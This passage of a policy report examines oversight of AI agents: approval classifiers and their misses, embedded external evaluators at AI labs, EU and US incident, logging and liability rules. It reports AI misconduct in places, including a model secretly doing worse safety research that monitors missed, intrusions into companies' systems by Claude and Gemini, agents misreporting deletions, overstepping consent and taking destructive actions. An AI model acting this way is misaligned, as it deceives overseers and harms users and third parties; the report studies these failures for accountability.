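A person who has stopped reading adds very little, even as a second check. The testers caught six commands that the classifier missed. If they had reviewed every command in addition to the classifier, the share caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had less reason to care than most users, because they were not working on their own projects and had no data to lose. They knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic was more cautious in its earlier account, where it called the classifier arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

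Data from real use agree with the study but are weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was riskier. The results also depend on an AI model's grading.

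Users pay more attention when the question is worth answering. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single commands. Some of these rejections must be about taste or efficiency rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. So the travel company would do better to ask its user once, before payment, with the dates, price and fare conditions on one screen, than to ask thirty times during the search.

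Many users had already turned off some or all approvals. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approvals entirely, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In October, it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. People will now see even fewer of these agents' actions, though the evidence suggests that little real scrutiny will be lost.

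The change also affects who can be blamed. A click from a tired user did little to prevent harm, but it left a record that someone had approved the action, which a company could point to afterwards. Human oversight required by law could be just as weak if companies provide it through a stream of requests that nobody reads.

### What the monitors miss

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent would overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier classified this as destructive but treated the vague request as permission. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

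Consent becomes harder to judge when one agent delegates to another. The first agent's task appears where the helper would normally see a user's message, so anything in the task looks authorised. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier when an agent hands over a task, while the user's original words are still available for comparison, and again when the helper returns its work. A company can do this among its own agents, but when the travel company's agent writes to the tour company's, neither company can check both sides of the exchange.

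Other tests gave lower miss rates. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it on artificial attacks and found that its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. No single figure describes its accuracy, because the tests used different cases and Anthropic was changing the system during those months. The highest miss rate came from real mistakes by an agent that was trying to help, which are probably closest to what an ordinary customer would face.

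Agents can cause some harm without taking any forbidden action. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that its monitors mostly missed this. A monitor that checks whether each action is permitted is poorly suited to detecting a lack of effort. Someone has to compare the finished work with what the agent could have done, which usually takes longer than real-time monitoring allows.

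### Who checks the company that runs the monitor

The company that runs a monitor decides what counts as harmful, how sensitive the monitor is and who hears about its alarms. Customers can notice some bad results themselves, but a developer that uses agents only internally, to write its code or run its experiments, has no customers to do so. Even so, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists close monitoring as its main safeguard for internal use, along with alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends.

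Testing a finished model reveals little about whether its actions can be checked as they happen. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders usually tested models shortly before release, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of the model and how its staff respond to worrying behaviour. An assessor has to work inside the company to check these procedures.

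METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, however, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published.

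### METR inside Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can see the information and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive details.

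The first major test of these terms came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose the existence of the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

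This is much better than saying nothing, because readers know how much they are taking on trust. But they still cannot check METR's reasoning. METR itself said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn different conclusions.

Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the full report or the missing information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A parliament is one of the forums that Bovens had in mind, and Anthropic did explain itself to the committee, but the committee could not judge the explanation without seeing the evidence.

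### Four assessors inside OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a narrower programme, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models).

Two of the four have tasks that directly concern monitoring. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. METR would set its own priorities and could find failures that OpenAI's monitors had missed. An assessment of the monitors themselves is also under discussion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of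 six that will spend four months examining, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their developers' control during internal use and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts.

Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks, starting in early December. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

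Apollo and Transluce face different restrictions on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but less reasonable for a finding that a monitor had failed months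 earlier.

Critics object mainly to the assessors' limited access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

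The objection about employees is serious for anyone assessing a monitor. The monitor's records show the alarms it raised and what happened to them, but they are less likely to show that staff ignored a certain type of alarm or that one team's agents ran without the monitor. An employee might mention either problem, especially if no manager had to approve the conversation first.

### What outsiders have learned about internal agents

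So far, these arrangements have revealed more about how much work internal agents do than about what they do wrong. According to White's summary, METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of this acceleration came from using AI in research and development. If so, AI systems inside Anthropic already do work that affects its next models, and very few people outside the company can examine that work.

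The finding does not show how often those agents exceed their permissions, or how many such cases the monitors catch. The commercial argument for secrecy is weaker for such figures than for research methods, because a competitor would learn little from them about building a better model. A developer could publish the share of its internal agents' actions that a monitor covers, the number of alarms, and the share of those alarms that staff examined. It could also let an assessor insert harmless imitations of harmful actions and publish how many the monitor caught. A detailed list of the misses could help someone evade the monitor, so the assessor might have to publish only totals.

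Assessors who depend on a company's invitation cannot insist on such figures. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors and set the terms of access, and OpenAI decides whether Transluce may see more. The assessors can put pressure on a company mainly by telling the public what it would not let them see.

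## Which other legal duties reach unseen actions?

Some legal duties apply to an agent's actions even if no one sees them, because the duties depend on what the system is for, how powerful its model is or which market it acts in. The EU's AI Act will require logs, human oversight and incident reports for uses it classes as high-risk, but lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, and they won't cover most agents that shop, make bookings or write code. Developers of the most capable models must already report certain incidents in the EU and California. Record-keeping rules are strictest in securities trading, where since 2018 EU firms have had to identify the algorithm behind an order.

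### What makes an agent high-risk

The AI Act regulates AI systems by function and does not define "agent". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system, so the ordinary rules apply to it. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act. The term is listed among emerging technologies in a set of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, but the Regulation attaches no duty to it.

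An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. That list covers particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it hard to avoid the high-risk class by rearranging an agent's work. Adding a person who approves the result would not change the class. Splitting a task among several agents would not change it either, because linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose would count as one system. An agent marketed as suitable for almost anything would also be classed as high-risk unless its provider consistently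 excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are still a draft, and the final version will not be binding.

Under this approach, an agent that ranks 500 job applicants overnight is covered even if nobody watches. But because the provider fixes the purpose before the agent acts, a coding agent that deletes a company's customer database does not become high-risk by doing so, however much damage follows.

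### Logs and human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and that help the provider and deployer monitor it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, any input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result.

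For everything else, the provider must work out which events are relevant. A recruitment agent might log each applicant's final score but not the details it relied on, and a rejected applicant who suspected discrimination would then have little to examine. Article 12 also has no rule on protecting logs from alteration. European standards bodies are drafting more detailed logging rules, which Nannini and colleagues expected to be finished no earlier than late 2026.

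Providers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the same minimum for deployers. The appropriate period should often be longer for a hiring tool, whose bias may take years to show. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. If an employer uses one company's recruitment agent, which runs on a second company's model, some of the evidence may be on the second company's servers, where neither duty applies.

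Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a "stop" button or similar means, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

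Neither article requires a person to approve every action, which is sensible because people quickly stop reading approval requests. But an overseer who doesn't know about a problem has no reason to press a stop button. If an agent can send 500 rejection emails in a minute, the overseer needs an alarm or a delay before the emails go out, and it is up to the provider and the deployer to arrange one. Deployers must also monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed.

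### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters for agents because their mistakes may pass through several other systems before they hurt anyone.

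Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider normally has 15 days to report, but only ten after a death, and two after a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several countries. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This should stop an agent's provider from quietly replacing the model or its instructions before anybody can reconstruct what happened.

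The deadlines run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If Article 73 had applied to the January intrusion by Claude Opus 4.6, the deadline would have run only from August, when Anthropic found it. A reporting duty therefore depends on monitoring, because a company that rarely checks for incidents will find few to report.

### What the delay changes

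The Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its recitals, the dates moved because technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

Sources disagree on whether incident reporting is also delayed. The Omnibus postpones three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and the duties on logging and oversight. The reporting duty is in Article 73, which belongs to Chapter IX. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a page in an unofficial online edition of the Act, gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, states that reporting starts with the other high-risk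 duties, in 2027 and 2028. The bank's reading is more convincing, because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply.

Many systems will remain exempt even after those dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model, so a company could keep selling an unchanged recruitment agent that it launched in November 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

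The exemption will be hard to apply to agents. A provider may replace an agent's language model every few months, which can change how the agent ranks applicants while its screens and advertised features stay the same. Such a replacement should count as a significant change, but the Omnibus does not settle whether it does. Nannini and colleagues describe how an agent's behaviour can also drift during use, for instance as it accumulates memories. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace this drift.

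### Incident duties for the most capable models

A second group of duties depends on the model. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must track, document and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, sets out how providers can comply.

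California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Large developers of similarly powerful models |
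| Deadline | Two days for critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's financial regulator |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

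SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

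Under California's SB 53, one kind of catastrophic risk is a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so the law is more likely to apply when no person is watching. However, its thresholds are so high that it would probably not have covered the known intrusions by Claude and Gemini, which caused no reported deaths or injuries and nothing close to a billion dollars of damage. Google could therefore have stayed silent about Gemini under California law even if it had accepted that the model misbehaved.

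The EU code is stricter because its five-day reporting deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, even if no one is hurt. Breaking into three companies' systems could well qualify. A provider might still argue that the breach was not serious because the model took nothing, or that an internal test outside Europe was outside the EU's jurisdiction. Even if the provider reported promptly, the report would go to the AI Office, and the public and the victims might not learn of it.

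New York nearly adopted a broader rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. That wording fits a runaway agent much better than a list of deaths and injuries does. The 2026 amendments largely replaced it with California's definitions. This spares developers from following two sets of rules, but it leaves out more of what agents do.

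SB 53 is more useful for agents that work inside AI companies. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give to the state in writing. The state therefore gets information about systems that have no customers, without relying on developers to volunteer it. But developers write the summaries themselves, and a summary of a risk assessment doesn't record what the agents did.

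### Guidance written for agents

Guidance written for agents is more detailed than any of these laws but has no legal force. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit what an agent can reach before they deploy it, to make particular people responsible for it, and to require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions.

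*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the most specific advice on records. It drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including auditability, which means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards.

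The companion report divides this work among several parties. An agent's developer should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their details, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. The developer should also let users inspect what the agent did for them. The deployer should protect the logs and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent. This last task is the hardest to assign in the Oslo example, because the travel company's agent and the tour company's agent write to each other directly and nobody coordinates both.

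Bengio and colleagues claim that regulators are converging on a baseline in which audit trails must be automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. They cite Article 12, the OECD's AI principles and Chinese guidance that tells operators to keep logs of user and system activity. The claim is too strong for the EU, since Article 12 requires automatic recording but doesn't mention tampering. It is better read as describing where experts would like the rules to go.

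In the United States, NIST's February 2026 plan on identifying agents and authorising their actions also covers tamper-proof logs and ways to link an action to the person who authorised it. NIST's standards are voluntary, so a company that ignores them breaks no law. However, a regulator, a court or a large customer could later hold companies to them as the measure of reasonable care.

### How securities markets record orders that nobody watched

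For decades, trading firms have used software to place orders, often thousands of times a second, so regulators could not assume that a person had seen each order. EU rules that took effect in January 2018 therefore require a record of who or what was responsible for each trade.

Suppose a fund asks a bank to sell shares, and the bank's software chooses the moment and the exchange. The bank must report the trade to its regulator by the end of the next working day. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/590, the report identifies the client, the person or algorithm that determined how to carry out the trade, and, if the bank made the investment decision, the person or algorithm within the bank that made it. Each algorithm has its own code name, which the bank must use consistently and may not reuse for another. Exchanges keep similar details for orders, including those that never led to a trade.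 Exchanges and their members must synchronise their clocks so that an investigator can put events from different firms in order.

Delegated Regulation 2017/589 adds controls that work while the software is running. Firms must check orders before sending them and monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. They must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, which the regulation calls "kill functionality".

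Records of this kind are valuable when harm comes from the combined actions of many programs. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators needed nearly five months to publish a full explanation, partly because they had to piece together data from many sources. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered exchanges to build a single audit trail to track every order across the market. No similar audit trail exists for agents that raise prices together in an online marketplace.

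The comparison holds best for actions that resemble trades, such as payments, bookings and bids. These have a few standard details and usually pass through a company that can refuse an incomplete request. A payment service could demand a code for the agent, much as a regulator demands one for an algorithm.

The case for requiring similar records is weaker for most other things an agent does. An order to sell shares means the same thing at every bank, but a click may delete a file or open a menu. Trading firms also need a licence, which they can lose, while anyone can run an agent. An investigator learns less from an algorithm's code name when the algorithm is a language model, because the same agent may behave differently after reading a malicious web page, even though its code has not changed. The record would therefore also need the agent's instructions and inputs. Finally, a bank already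 knows who its clients are, but a law that required every web request to carry the same information would expose what people read as well as what they buy.

### One agent, two uses

Suppose a company offers a shopping agent to consumers in the EU. The agent compares products, fills in forms and pays, and its marketing doesn't suggest any use listed in Annex III. An employer then sets up the same agent to read CVs, rank applicants and send rejections. The table compares the main duties in the two cases. The duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, unless the system is exempt as an older product.

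| Duty | Shopping | Screening applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Yes, if the agent interacts with them | Yes, if the agent interacts with them |
| Protect personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Yes | Yes, with limits on decisions that no person takes part in |
| Verify the payer under payment law | Yes, by payment companies | Not relevant |
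| Record events automatically and keep the logs | No | Yes, for at least six months |
| Design the agent for human oversight and assign trained people to it | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents under Article 73 | No | Yes |
| Tell people that a high-risk system is assessing them | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents involving the underlying model | Yes, by the model's provider, if the model has systemic risk | Yes, on the same condition |

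The GDPR applies to more unseen actions than its place in the table suggests, because it covers the use of personal data whether or not anyone sees it. In the Oslo example, Ana could ask the travel company what data it holds about her and who has received it. If the agent sent her details to the wrong company, the travel company would normally have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. A company must also be able to show that it follows the GDPR's principles, which is difficult without some record of what its agent did. But the GDPR would not require the travel company to record why the agent chose a non-refundable fare.

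In the second case, the employer takes on more than a deployer's duties. The European Commission notes in the draft guidelines that anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may become its provider. The employer would then be responsible for designing the logs and the oversight as well as using them. If the shopping company had advertised its agent for "any task at work" without excluding recruitment, it would probably have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

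The line between the two uses is less clear than it looks in the table. In the European Commission's examples, an agent that only checks whether a lawyer is on the official register is not high-risk, because this is a narrow procedural task. An assistant that helps a jobseeker find vacancies is not high-risk either, because it works for the candidate. But a consumer platform that ranks self-employed people for odd jobs is high-risk, because the ranking affects their livelihoods.

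This last example could bring some shopping agents into the high-risk class. If the travel company's agent ranked self-employed tour guides for its customers, it would do much the same as that platform. A footnote in the guidelines excludes systems that assess a proposal rather than the person behind it, which might cover comparing two guides' prices but not their reviews. Most developers of shopping agents probably don't expect employment rules to apply to them, and the final guidelines should clarify whether they do.

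### Should every agent keep a log?

The best argument for a general logging duty is that agents have so far caused harm mostly in uses outside the high-risk list. Apparently none of the 2025 and 2026 cases above involved a use in Annex III. The agents were taking security tests, writing code, researching health costs, sending email and buying eggs. A duty that depends on an agent's intended purpose misses these cases because the harm came from what the agent was able to do. Nannini and colleagues make a related point when they advise providers to begin by listing an agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

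A general duty to keep logs would also give outsiders records they could demand. Many companies already keep logs to find bugs, so the additional cost might be modest. But companies can delete these logs whenever they like. The Omnibus lets the AI Office order a company under its supervision to retain data and explain its system, but such an order cannot recover a log that the company never made.

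Those who prefer sector rules can point to securities trading, where the records are useful because regulators knew which details mattered. A law for all agents would have to cover a hospital's assistant and a teenager's game-playing bot in the same words, so it would probably end up as vague as Article 12, and companies would log a great deal without recording what an investigator needs. It would also require a legal definition of "agent", which the EU has so far avoided, and create large new stores of personal data. The Omnibus moves towards sector rules by transferring AI in machinery to the EU's machinery law, which must have equivalent requirements for high-risk systems, including logging, by August 2028.

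The delay of the high-risk rules also supports this side. The EU postponed logging duties for a limited set of systems because the standards were not ready, so a duty for every agent would presumably have taken even longer. Until there are standards, small companies would have to guess what to record because, unlike large ones, they could not afford lawyers to tell them.

Sector rules work well where a regulator already oversees the whole activity, as in trading, but less well for an agent whose task crosses several sectors. On the Oslo trip, payment law covers the charge, data protection law covers Ana's details, and the airline and the hotel have their own booking records. No sector's rules cover the step where the agent turned "under 1,500 euros" into a non-refundable fare, because that step took place in the travel company's harness before any regulated transaction began. Coding agents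 have a similar problem, since no regulator is responsible for software development in general. The case for a broader duty is therefore strongest for the agent's own decisions and instructions, which no bank, airline or exchange can record.

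## Who answers when an action passes through several companies?

When several companies contribute to an agent's harmful action, who has to pay depends largely on the kind of harm. US contract law tends to hold users to what their agents buy. New EU rules will make an agent's manufacturer pay for injuries, damaged property and lost private data, but not for purely financial losses. Someone who loses only money may have to prove that a particular company was careless, and a third party may not know an agent was involved.

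### A cancelled flight

Suppose the travel company bought its booking agent from a software firm. The agent runs on another company's language model and reaches airlines through a fourth company's connector. In January, the user had also booked Ana a flight to Madeira for a job interview on 8 March, the day after the Oslo trip, and Ana had paid for it. While arranging the Oslo flights, the agent finds this booking in the user's account, mistakes it for a leftover from an earlier plan and cancels it. The airline emails the account holder, who overlooks the message. Ana finds out at the airport, pays 190 euros for another seat and assumes the airline made a mistake.

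| Party | What it controls | What it can see | How it may have contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training and built-in safeguards | The text it processes, if it keeps logs | Trained a model that guesses when it should ask |
| Maker of the agent | The harness and its standing instructions | Perhaps only error reports | Included no check before cancellations |
| Connector supplier | The operations on offer and the details each one requires | The cancellation call and the airline's reply | Did not keep the reference that links the call to the agent's task |
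| Travel company | The agent's permissions and the points where it needs approval | The full log | Let the agent cancel any booking in the account |
| User | The request and access to the account | The closing summary and the airline's email | Overlooked the email |

Each company might be able to show that it did its part acceptably, even if the parts did not fit together. Shi and DiFranzo describe several such mismatches. For example, a model provider may document its safeguards while a deployer gives the agent far too much access, or a company may require approval but request it only after the payment. *When the Machine Starts to Act*, a researcher's essay on agents, adds that blame could also fall on the person who connected the tool or the person who failed to review the log. In this example, both would probably work for the travel company.

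The user has the least control. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out that users can neither see nor change the model's weights, the standing instructions, the tools or the safety filters that shape what an agent does. Nannini and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act treats a model and an agent built on it as different things, so the model's provider, the agent's provider and the deployer can each have different duties.

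### Contracts that nobody reviewed

US law had rules for automated contracts long before language models. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a model law from 1999, is in force in every state except New York. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without a person's review. Under its central rule, *Section 14* in the Massachusetts version, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. If two companies' agents in Boston agreed on a harbour tour, neither company could escape the contract merely because no employee had read the exchange.

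The official notes to the Act state that such programs bind "the user of the machine". The federal E-SIGN Act also upholds contracts made through electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's analysis, says this suggests that responsibility falls on the user by default. In one of its examples, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food, the agent orders 101 two-packs, and the user may owe the seller for all of them.

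Proskauer also finds a weakness in the reasoning behind the rule. According to the notes, the intention a contract requires comes from "the programming and use of the machine", which assumes that the programmer and the user want roughly the same thing. But a developer could program a shopping agent to favour a partner's shop over cheaper ones, and the user would then be bound by a purchase that partly served someone else's purpose.

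Under section 10 of the Act, people can undo a mistake made in dealing with another party's electronic agent if the agent gave them no chance to correct it. This does not clearly cover a mistake by a person's own agent. Otherwise, the user must rely on ordinary contract law, such as the rules on mistakes and grossly unfair terms, because the Act is expressly not a general contract statute.

A user who has to pay the seller might try to recover the money from the agent's developer. But the terms of early AI devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the product did and required users to cover claims arising from its use. Similarly, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade-press article, reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from their AI agents. Courts may refuse to enforce some of these terms, but a user would have to go to court to establish that.

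The contract rules mainly protect sellers, who need to rely on an order without knowing what the user told the agent. They do little for Ana, who made no contract through the agent. At most, the airline might use similar reasoning to treat the cancellation as the user's own act, which would leave Ana with a claim against her friend.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

If a human travel agent had wrongly cancelled the flight, Ana might have had a claim against the agent and perhaps the agent's employer. The law of agency covers people who act on behalf of others. In the US, it requires an agent to be loyal, careful and obedient, and to tell the client what the client would want to know. An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it.

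Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents do not meet the conditions for this legal role in any case. Agency law assumes one client and one agent, but several companies shape an AI agent's behaviour. They also collect examples of agents failing in each duty. In one study, most of the 23 language models tested recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. One agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names when they were still in its working context. Another reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. These examples show that agents can fail in each duty, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

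The law also relies on human agents having something to lose. A dishonest broker risks money, reputation and sometimes prison, but an AI agent risks none of these, so liability can influence its behaviour only through the companies behind it.

Some scholars want to hold those companies liable by applying to AI providers the rule that employers answer for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their work. Cheong and colleagues object that courts judge the scope of employment partly by human failings, such as drunkenness or personal motives, which agents don't have. This objection seems answerable, because a court could still decide whether an action was a foreseeable way of doing the assigned job badly, as cancelling the wrong flight while arranging a trip clearly is. It is harder to decide who counts as the employer when the travel company, the agent's maker and the model provider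 all direct the agent's work.

### Proving carelessness

People who have no contract with whoever harmed them usually sue for negligence. They must generally show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, did not take reasonable care and thereby caused the damage. The same harmful action by an AI agent could result from too little testing, a risk the company knowingly took, or a compromise meant to prevent something worse. Cheong and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly tell these apart without internal logs or the developer's instructions.

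There is also no settled idea of what a careful AI agent does. Courts can compare a surgeon with other surgeons because the profession has licences, codes and a long record of malpractice cases. Benchmarks rank AI agents by how many tasks they complete, but a judge can't use these rankings to decide how many wrongly cancelled flights are acceptable.

Claims are easier when they target a decision people made. Ana would not have to explain why the model misread her booking if she could show that the travel company let its agent cancel other passengers' flights without confirmation. But the evidence for this is in the travel company's settings and log. Many courts are also reluctant to award compensation for purely financial loss when the defendant injured nobody and damaged nothing, so Ana could prove carelessness and still not recover her 190 euros.

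### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires claimants to show only that a product was defective and caused their damage, not that anyone was careless. EU countries must have it in their national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from that date.

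The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly includes software. Under its recitals, software counts even if customers reach it only through the cloud, and providers of AI systems are manufacturers. In the example, the software firm would be a manufacturer, and so would the travel company if it put its own name on the agent. The model provider could also be liable if its model was a defective component that made the whole agent defective. Non-commercial free and open-source software is exempt.

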